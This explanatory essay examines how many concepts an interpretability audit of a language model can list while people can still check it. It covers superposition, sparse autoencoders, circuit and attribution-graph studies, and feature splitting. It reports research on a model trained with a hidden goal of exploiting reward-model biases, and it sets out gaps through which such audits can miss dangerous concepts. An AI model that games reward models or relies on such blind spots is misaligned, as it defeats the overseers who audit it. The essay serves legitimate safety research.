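# How many concepts an AI audit can list and still be checked by people

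## What a concept inventory is and why its size matters

A concept inventory is a list of the concepts that an AI model represents internally. Each entry pairs something measurable inside the model with a readable name, such as "French text" or "security flaw in code". The idea comes from interpretability, the field that studies how trained models work on the inside. Safety researchers took it up because a test only shows how a model behaved on the questions someone thought to ask. A list of everything the model represents might help auditors judge how it would behave in other cases.

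A concept inventory that closely matches the model may need millions of entries, but people can carefully examine only a few thousand. How large an inventory can get before people can no longer check it properly depends on what the entries are, how researchers find them and what the auditors hope to conclude.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector for that token, called the activation, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Most current language models are transformers, and in these researchers look mainly at the residual stream and the neurons. The residual stream is a running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Neurons are units inside each layer that output one number apiece.

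A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a concept. The further the activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and when several concepts are present their vectors add up. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. It is harder to say what makes one direction a feature and another a mixture of features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and tentatively settles on a slightly circular one, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper rejects defining features as "concepts humans understand" because a model might find a useful chemical structure that no chemist has described. Such a feature would be hard to list in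 an inventory, since every entry needs a name.

Auditors can't list a model's concepts simply by going through its neurons, because many neurons don't seem to stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to each other.

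In four dimensions, only four directions can all be at right angles to one another, but twelve fit if angles as small as 60 degrees are allowed. These are the four axes and the eight directions of the form (±½, ±½, ±½, ±½), counting a direction and its opposite once. The twelve form three sets of four perpendicular directions, which mathematicians call mutually unbiased bases. *Kerdock Codes Determine Unitary 2-Designs* (2019) defines such bases in N dimensions as ones where any two vectors from different bases overlap by exactly 1/√N. Real space has room for at most N/2 + 1 of these bases, according to *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008), and known constructions reach that limit for N = 4 and N = 4,096. A vector of 4,096 numbers therefore has room for 2,049 bases, or 8,392,704 directions, with every pair at least 89.1 degrees apart. Allowing smaller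 angles makes room for even more.

Overlapping features interfere with each other. With an overlap of 1/64, a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of up to 0.016 on every other feature, which is harmless on its own. If 300 features are active at once with random signs, the false readings typically add up to about √300/64, or 0.27. If 4,096 are active, they add up to about 1, as large as a real signal. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

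Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn this trade-off in training. They trained a tiny model to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them, with a final step (a ReLU) that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were always present, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon overlap by 0.31, and the ReLU, helped by a negative offset, can filter out much of the resulting interference. The result is clear, but these were toy networks, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones.

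That doubt is now an open dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons of an early image model. He also estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still build on the superposition hypothesis and add that even with a perfect list of features, the links between them would remain tangled.

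A separate objection is that one direction need not have only one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that pushed a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt searched for that direction by optimisation, so the model may not use it in normal operation.

The dispute over neurons matters less for the length of the list than it might seem, because an inventory made of neurons is also long. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) points out that large language models have millions of them. The inventory also doesn't shrink as models improve. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, about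 twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features do lie in superposition, someone has to recover them from the activations. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), fits in three lines, where x is the activation:

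c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix M is a direction corresponding to one unit. Multiplying by M measures how far the activation extends along each direction, the bias b shifts the results, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second line, the decoder, adds the directions together in the amounts c to give a reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes the loss. Its first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and its second is the sum of the amounts in c, multiplied by a constant α that sets how heavily sparsity counts. Researchers call the units latents and the full set of them a dictionary. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that the term "latent" distinguishes the tool's output from a "feature", a word that people use for several different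 things. A latent is a candidate that still has to be checked against the model's features.

In an invented example, each activation has three numbers and the dictionary has five latents. The token is "not", in an English contract that mentions *force majeure*, and its activation is x = (3, 0.2, 2). The offset is −0.2 for every latent, and α is 0.4.

| Latent | Direction | Product with x | After offset and ReLU |
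|---|---|---|---|
| legal text | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| French | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |
| negation | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| cookery | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.96 | 0 |
| computer code | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −1.72 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.8 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.8, 0, 1.8). Each of the three numbers is off by 0.2, so the reconstruction error is 0.12. The sparsity term is 0.4 × 4.6 = 1.84, so the loss is 1.96. With no offset, the autoencoder would have kept the faint trace of French and rebuilt the activation perfectly, but the sparsity term alone would have been 0.4 × 5.2 = 2.08. The loss on this token is therefore lower when the offset removes the trace. An auditor reading the result sees legal text and negation but not French, although the dictionary has a latent for it.

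Larger dictionaries work on the same principle, with some refinements. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, using separate weights for the encoder and decoder. It also multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder vector, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the amounts tiny and the vectors long. Training uses only the activations, not what the model later does with them. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage because a latent's effect on the model's output can then serve as an independent check.

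People easily confuse the total number of latents in a dictionary with the number active on a token. In the example, these are five and two. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, but on average fewer than 300 were active on a token, or less than one in 100,000. Explaining why the model produced a particular word may involve only those few hundred, while a statement about everything the model represents involves all 34 million.

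### Safety by listing every feature

The inventory was attractive because it would support statements of that second kind. Elhage and colleagues wanted a reason to be confident that a model will never do things such as deliberately deceive. They saw a complete list of features as a kind of "universal quantifier", the logical term for "for all". Someone who can make claims about all of a model's features can say that none of them is of a certain kind. A complete list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for, since it would, in a sense, cover all of the network's behaviour.

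Superposition makes it hard to list a model's features. Without it, one could go through the neurons in the best case, or otherwise find one direction at a time and remove it before looking for the next. But when features are in superposition, removing a direction also removes parts of the features that overlap with it. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that can list the features a solution to superposition. The sparse autoencoder is an attempt at such a method.

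Olah, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, returned to this hope a year later. Machine learning normally works with averages over a range of inputs, but safety requires claims such as "a model will never lie", which must hold in the worst case and on inputs unlike any seen before. A complete set of features might offer "a hook to enumerate over", though Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative.

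The simplest hope, that an auditor could search the list and find no deception, fails even if the list is perfect. A capable model has to represent deception to understand a crime novel, so a good inventory will include it. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, and cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Elhage and colleagues had foreseen this problem in a footnote and suggested a subtler claim, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits (sets of units and links that together produce one behaviour). *Critiques of Interpretability*, which calls the whole approach "enumerative safety", argues that risk often comes from high-level behaviour, which someone inspecting features in isolation can miss.

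Moving from features to circuits answers much of that objection, but it makes the inventory larger. A million entries have about 500 billion possible pairs, and although most will never interact, somebody has to find out which ones do.

### Coverage, surveyability and breakdown

An audit of this sort needs an inventory with both coverage and surveyability. Coverage is the share of what a model represents or does that the inventory accounts for. An inventory is surveyable if it is small and ordered enough for a competent person to check all of it. An inventory whose only entry is "text" is perfectly surveyable but useless. At the other extreme, Sharkey and colleagues observe that making dictionaries ever larger and sparser would eventually assign one latent to each piece of data. The resulting inventory would be complete, but people would learn nothing from it.

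Coverage rises slowly with an inventory's length because so many concepts are rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know of people, including some of the paper's own authors, who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that a model represents ten million concepts and that the concept at rank r appears in text in proportion to 1/r, roughly as words do. An inventory of the 3,000 most common concepts would cover about 51 percent of all appearances, one of 100,000 would cover 72 percent, and one of a million would cover 86 percent. If reviewers have time to read only 3,000 entries, the share of the inventory they read falls from 100 percent to 3 percent and then to 0.3 percent as it grows. The entries they read still cover at most 51 percent of appearances. Those entries make up only 0.03 percent of the concepts the model represents,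 and this figure is more relevant to an auditor looking for something rare.

A long inventory can be easier to understand if it is organized. Olah compares a model's features to a large database, which people can understand despite its many entries because it has a structure. Some neurons in language models appear to follow the pattern "token X in language Y". A thousand tokens in fifty languages would make 50,000 entries, but a reviewer could understand them all by learning that one pattern. This works only if the entries do follow the pattern, and a reviewer who relies on it would miss an entry that doesn't.

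Another option is to have a second AI model read the inventory. Olah expects that this may prove necessary but has reservations, and compares the result to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no person can take in as a whole. People would also have to decide whether to trust the auditing model, and ways around that problem could make interpretability more likely to fail when other safety methods do. This is why the definition of surveyability requires that a person do the reading.

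Oversight by inventory fails when an audit reports a pass even though reviewers left entries unread or misread them, or the list omitted concepts. If reviewers read 3,000 of a million entries, 997,000 go unread. Reviewers can also misread an entry whose label is too broad. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that activates on apostrophes, but not on all of them. They found two others that cover apostrophes in different contexts, one of them for words such as "don't" and "won't". A reviewer who took the label "apostrophes" literally would think the first latent covered them all. Even a small error rate matters at this scale, since one misreading in 10,000 leaves a hundred wrong entries in a million.

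Missing entries are the hardest to notice, and dangerous concepts may be especially likely to be missing. Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, raises this problem with a proposed safety argument that relies on monitoring features such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. In a model fit for release, those features should hardly ever activate on ordinary text, so researchers have few examples from which to find or label them. The choice of text can also leave out less dangerous concepts. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat had them.

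Nothing alerts auditors to these faults, because they can't object to an entry that nobody read or that was never in the inventory. Auditors who read 3,000 entries out of a million can report that they found nothing dangerous among those 3,000, and this limited claim may well be true, but their work doesn't show that the model contains nothing dangerous.

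## Deciding what the audit has to show

The number of entries auditors have to examine depends on what they want to claim. They may want to explain why a model gave a particular output, show that it has a certain fault, find out what a round of training changed, or rule out dangerous concepts altogether. Only the last of these requires a complete inventory.

### Four claims and what each one needs

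| Claim | Entries needed | Effect of a missing entry |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation: why the model gave this output | Those that mattered on this prompt, from about ten to several thousand | The account is less accurate, and tests show roughly by how much |
| Detection: the model has this fault | One, or a small group | The auditors may overlook a fault, but any fault they did find is still there |
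| Comparison: what training changed | Those that differ between the two versions | The auditors may overlook a change |
| All-clear: no dangerous concept exists anywhere in the model | All of them | The claim may be false without anyone noticing |

An audit can detect a fault with very few entries. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined a variant of Anthropic's model Claude with a hidden goal. It had been trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. As a result, it tended to follow a poem with a second rhyme about the task of writing it. The researchers found a group of latents that stood for reward-model biases. Suppressing these latents reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 percent to 12 percent. It also reduced how often the model recommended calling the emergency number 911 in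 response to a question about law schools, from 42 percent of samples to 6 percent. The researchers could establish that the model had this fault without knowing what the millions of other latents stood for.

Showing that the fault was gone would have been much harder. The same model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup. Suppressing the bias latents changed its answer to "vegetables", but they had contributed only weakly to "chocolate". Stronger pathways to that answer ran through ordinary cooking latents, such as those for herbs. To claim that removing the bias latents had eliminated the fault, an auditor would need to know every pathway that leads to it. An auditor comparing two versions of a model can skip whatever they share, but would still need to account for everything that changed before claiming that training added nothing dangerous.

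Auditors need the whole list to give an all-clear, because a single dangerous concept would refute it, and that concept may be missing from a partial list. Lindsey and colleagues think that if their methods found no problem, this would be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that auditors see a 10 percent chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and their search would find it three times out of ten. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to 7.2 percent. A search that succeeds 95 times out of 100 would lower it to about 0.6 percent. But for a search of an inventory to succeed that often, the inventory would have to contain the dangerous concept, and a reviewer would have to read that entry, at least 95 times out of 100.

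Explanations of single outputs are easier to check, because auditors have the output and can measure how much of it they have accounted for.

### Testing an explanation

When researchers explain one behaviour by identifying a circuit, they test the explanation in two ways. They can keep only the circuit and switch off everything else, to see how much of the behaviour survives. Or they can switch off the circuit and leave the rest of the model running, in which case the behaviour should disappear. They usually switch off a unit by mean ablation, which fixes its activation at the average over some set of texts.

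Both tests need a number m that measures the behaviour. After "The parents", for example, a model should prefer "are" to "is", and m can be the difference between the scores it gives the two words. If M is the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the model with every unit fixed at its average, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything fixed and 3.3 with only the circuit working. Faithfulness is then 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. If removing the circuit leaves m at 1.2, the same formula gives 0.2 for the rest of the model. For a perfect circuit, these two scores would be 1 and 0.

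A circuit can pass one test and fail the other because models often do the same thing in several ways at once. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found two paths, one from Dallas to Texas to Austin and one directly from Dallas to Austin. A circuit that included only one of two such paths might do well when kept alone, but the behaviour would partly survive its removal.

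The choice of average also affects how much a circuit has to explain. If the average comes from sentences of the same pattern, the fixed units still carry the information that a verb comes next, and the circuit only has to account for the choice between singular and plural. An average over general text removes that information, so the circuit has to account for it too. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* but call it an imperfect measure. They think full confidence would take some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference.

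### How many units subject-verb agreement takes

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied these tests to Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on its layers and looked for the circuits behind subject-verb agreement in four sentence patterns, from "The parents are" to "The secretaries near the cars have". They paired each sentence with one that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

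Switching off every latent in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated each one's effect. The estimate is the gradient (the rate at which m changes as the latent's activation changes) multiplied by the difference in activation between the two partner sentences. They kept the latents whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the circuit larger and usually more faithful.

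On new sentences, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Not all of these nodes were concepts, because Marks and colleagues also treated the autoencoder's reconstruction error at each point as a node. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, performance dropped severely. They also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, since units in the earliest layers respond to particular words that might not recur in the test sentences.

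They raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. The circuit handled sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does", where a clause separates subject and verb. Some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the end of the clause and carried that information across it, and a final group promoted the matching verb form. This is a sensible algorithm, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning it accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour.

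A partial account can be enough to repair a fault. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it could succeed using gender alone. The classifier's circuit contained 67 latents. The researchers examined every one, judged 55 irrelevant to a person's profession and switched those off. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, while the share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54 percent, close to chance. The question was narrow enough for people to read the whole list. The same exercise failed with neurons because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

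Neurons did much better two years later. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same four sentence patterns in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, but with Llama 3.1 8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to evaluate it. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests.

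Neurons sit in a part of each layer called the MLP, which mixes their signals before adding the result to the residual stream. Marks and colleagues had counted the mixed outputs as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations from before the mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's effect with a better method, called RelP, which needs one backward pass through the model instead of the ten that the older method needed as they ran it. The earlier figure of 1,500 therefore probably reflects the measurement method more than anything about language models, although the two models also differed. Any such count is an upper limit, because a better search may find a smaller circuit that does equally well.

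A list of neurons is also an incomplete explanation, because a reviewer has to know how the neurons affect one another. Arora and colleagues studied the 1,000 most important neurons, which had up to 500,000 possible links on each example. They needed about 100,000 of those links to reach faithfulness above 80 percent. A reviewer could read 200 neuron labels in a day or two, but not 100,000 links.

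For the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 neurons. From these they chose by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's answer in the way the group's label would suggest. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing just one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These 23 neurons give a clear explanation that the experiments support, but they are less than a tenth of the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

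### Attribution graphs and the time they take

The agreement circuits describe a whole family of similar sentences, but an auditor investigating an incident is more likely to have one prompt and one troubling answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this case, called the attribution graph.

They start with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what the MLPs will add to the residual stream, so its latents can replace the neurons. The largest one for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token.

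With latents in place of all its neurons, the small model's most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the test cases, all of which the original model got right but with less than 80 percent confidence. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the substitution's errors back. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The output then matches the original exactly, but only for that prompt. In the resulting graph, the nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs, and each link shows how much one node contributes to another.

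Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the next step is to prune the graph to the nodes that most influence the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. Ameisen and colleagues give the results of four pruning settings for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. The last column is calculated from the other two.

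| Nodes kept | Completeness | Percentage points gained per added node |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 55 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 236 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes. It differs from faithfulness, defined above, because it is calculated from the graph and not measured by switching off parts of the model. Plotted against the number of nodes, completeness would rise steeply over the first 27 and be almost flat by the end, where the last 99 nodes add four percentage points. An auditor who stops at 55 nodes, the default setting, has a graph that a person can read in full, but it doesn't account for 30 percent of the influence, which may include the part that matters for safety.

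Many graphs are larger, and even after pruning they often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Researchers then group similar nodes by hand. In one prompt, three latents responded to different forms of the word "Digital", but only its first letter mattered for the acronym. Grouping the latents made the graph easier to read but discarded the differences between them.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by switching off latents in the original model. One latent's influence on another in the graph correlated fairly well with the measured effect (0.72, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly). Predictions were reasonable one layer later but much worse over many layers.

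The method fails on some prompts. Because the graph takes the attention patterns as given, it can't show how the model arrived at them. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and the graph traced this to a latent for text that follows "(b)". The graph didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right answer. In another case, the model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious gap for an audit, since attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text.

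Lindsey and colleagues, who used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases "existence proofs", meaning that each shows that a mechanism operates in one context but not how widely it applies. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each attempt takes three hours whether or not it succeeds, a satisfying explanation takes twelve hours on average, and a person working 1,800 hours a year would produce 150. Each graph also starts from the output at a single position, but the reasoning of current models can run to thousands of words.

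In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated both the grouping of nodes and the writing of labels, which earlier studies had done by hand. They tested the labels by having a language model predict, from the label alone, how strongly each group would respond to a text or affect the output. On eight groups from the Dallas question, labels written by people and by a language model predicted responses to the input about equally well, with average correlations of 0.779 and 0.774. The model's labels were better at predicting effects on the output, at 0.812 against 0.648. This is a small sample from one well-studied question, and people still chose the number of groups. But if the result holds more widely, people would spend most of their time checking explanations instead of writing them.

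### Models built to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code with a method meant to keep the models' circuits small from the start. A weight is the strength of a connection inside a network, and in an ordinary transformer, which they call dense, almost all the weights are nonzero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

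The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that kept the model's error below a fixed level when every other node was held at its average value. When sparse and dense models performed equally well overall, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

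The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 links. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. This explanation is complete, at least for the texts in the task. Gao and colleagues write that the method of Marks and colleagues needs thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of links to explain behaviour. Marks and colleagues gave a figure of 100 nodes for explaining most of a behaviour, so the larger figure presumably refers to explaining nearly all of it.

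Another circuit decided whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket where it needs two. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a high faithfulness score, because it concerned inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

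However, the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They think complex behaviour in a more capable model would produce extremely large circuits, even on optimistic assumptions. A more practical suggestion is to train a sparse counterpart to an existing model on one important kind of task, such as tasks involving deception or refusal. So far they have only preliminary results from linking the two kinds of model.

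Later work examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. An inventory of weights would be very long, since even these small models can have millions of nonzero ones.

### Why short explanations don't add up to a short list

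Even if a hundred latents can explain most of one output, a few thousand can't explain the whole model, as addition shows. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues also studied all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In the smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 latents were prominent on these problems. A single narrow skill in a research model would use up most or all of the few thousand entries that people can examine carefully.

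Explanations of similar outputs also overlap less than one might expect. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. An auditor who had learned which latents produced "during" in one sentence would have to redo at least some of that work for the next.

When a latent does recur, it may play a different role. One of the Texas latents in the Dallas question responds to text about law and government in Texas. The link to law mattered little for the answer "Austin", but it could be decisive in a prompt about a court case. A label that is good enough for one explanation may therefore be too narrow or too broad for the inventory.

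The links are even harder to combine. In principle, a transcoder gives each pair of latents a fixed connection strength that applies to every prompt. But with millions of latents writing to the same residual stream, many strong connections have no effect because they join latents that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by giving more weight to pairs that are often active at the same time, but this also hides cases where one latent consistently prevents another from activating. Such cases matter for safety. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions by default, and that latents for familiar names suppress this default. When they suppress it wrongly, the model can make up an answer.

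A rough calculation gives an idea of the effort needed to build a complete inventory out of explanations. Suppose a model has N latents and each explanation names k of them, drawn at random. After n explanations, the expected share of latents named at least once is

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

With 10 million latents and 100 drawn at random for each explanation, it takes about 69,000 explanations to name half of the latents. At three hours each, that is more than a hundred years of work for one person, even if every attempt succeeds. Naming 99 percent would take about 460,000 explanations. Assuming random drawing is optimistic, because a concept that is active only in rare and dangerous situations might never turn up.

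## Choosing what counts as one concept

The estimate of 460,000 explanations is based on a model with an assumed ten million latents. Researchers choose the number of latents before they train a dictionary, so that number isn't a fact about the model. Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the same activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

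An auditor needs only the single latent in the smallest dictionary to find out whether the model recognises the city at all. To switch the concept off using the largest dictionary, the auditor must find all eleven latents, because any that remain will keep part of it working. If every concept in the smallest dictionary split into eleven, the pieces would take up 11 million of the 34 million latents in the largest, leaving 23 million for new concepts.

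It is also unclear what it means for a unit to stand for one concept. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five tests in current use: whether a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, fits a short description, plays a single causal role in the model, or resists being split into smaller parts. The same unit can pass one test and fail another, and arguments for different kinds of unit often rely on different tests.

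### Splitting and absorption

The San Francisco example is a case of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues saw it in a small model, where one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters) became three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting makes an inventory longer, but each narrower entry can still be accurate.

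Absorption does more damage, because a specific latent takes over cases from a general one. Suppose a model represents "American city" and "San Francisco" as two directions at right angles, and text about San Francisco contains both at strength 1. With one latent for each direction, both are active and their amounts add up to 2. If the San Francisco latent's decoder direction is instead turned halfway towards "American city", that latent can rebuild the whole activation alone, with an amount of √2 (about 1.41). The reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is lower, so training favours this arrangement. The "American city" latent must then stay inactive on text about San Francisco, which a negative weight in its encoder can achieve.

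The general latent still responds to Chicago, Boston and Denver, so a reviewer who looks at its examples will label it "American city" without seeing the exception. If auditors used a general latent for fraud as an alarm, they could miss any kind of fraud that had its own latent. The apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues described fits this pattern.

One remedy is to build a hierarchy into the dictionary. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from a small set of latents, then from larger sets that each include the previous one. Because the small set must also work alone, a general latent is less likely to stay inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers. Reviewers could read the general entries first and then follow only the branches that seem relevant, but they would still miss a dangerous entry under a harmless heading.

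### The search for a canonical set

Dictionary size would matter less if large enough dictionaries converged on the model's true concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units can be divided further).

To test for completeness, they moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one lowered the reconstruction error, the latent supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already had the information, which was now being counted twice.

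Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below about 0.7. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the work by Bussmann and Leask, gives the results of adding each latent from a dictionary of 1,536 latents to one of 768.

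| Greatest similarity to a latent in the smaller dictionary | Error fell | Error rose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| More than 0.7 | 281 | 598 | 879 |

By this measure, 43 percent of the latents in the larger dictionary were new. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had nothing close to it. Adding all 657 new latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 percent, so it was clearly incomplete. The share of new latents is less certain, because about a third of those classed as similar also reduced the error, and Bussmann and Leask call their threshold somewhat arbitrary.

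They also built a "stitched" dictionary by adding only the novel latents from each larger size and then retraining the decoder. With 40,214 latents, it rebuilt activations better than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. Auditors might therefore be able to remove many near-duplicates from a long inventory. However, the stitched dictionaries used more latents at a time, which gave them an advantage. One with 10,485 latents had about 110 active per token, against 44 for an ordinary dictionary with 12,288.

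Large dictionaries also contain latents that look like compounds. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description needs two of them, such as "blue" and "square". With nine latents, one for every combination, each description needs only one. Because training rewards sparsity, a dictionary with room for all nine will tend to learn them. Similarly, the 50,000 entries of the form "token X in language Y" would shrink to 1,050 if the dictionary had separate entries for tokens and languages.

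To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units and used about four of them to describe each latent. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's units picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

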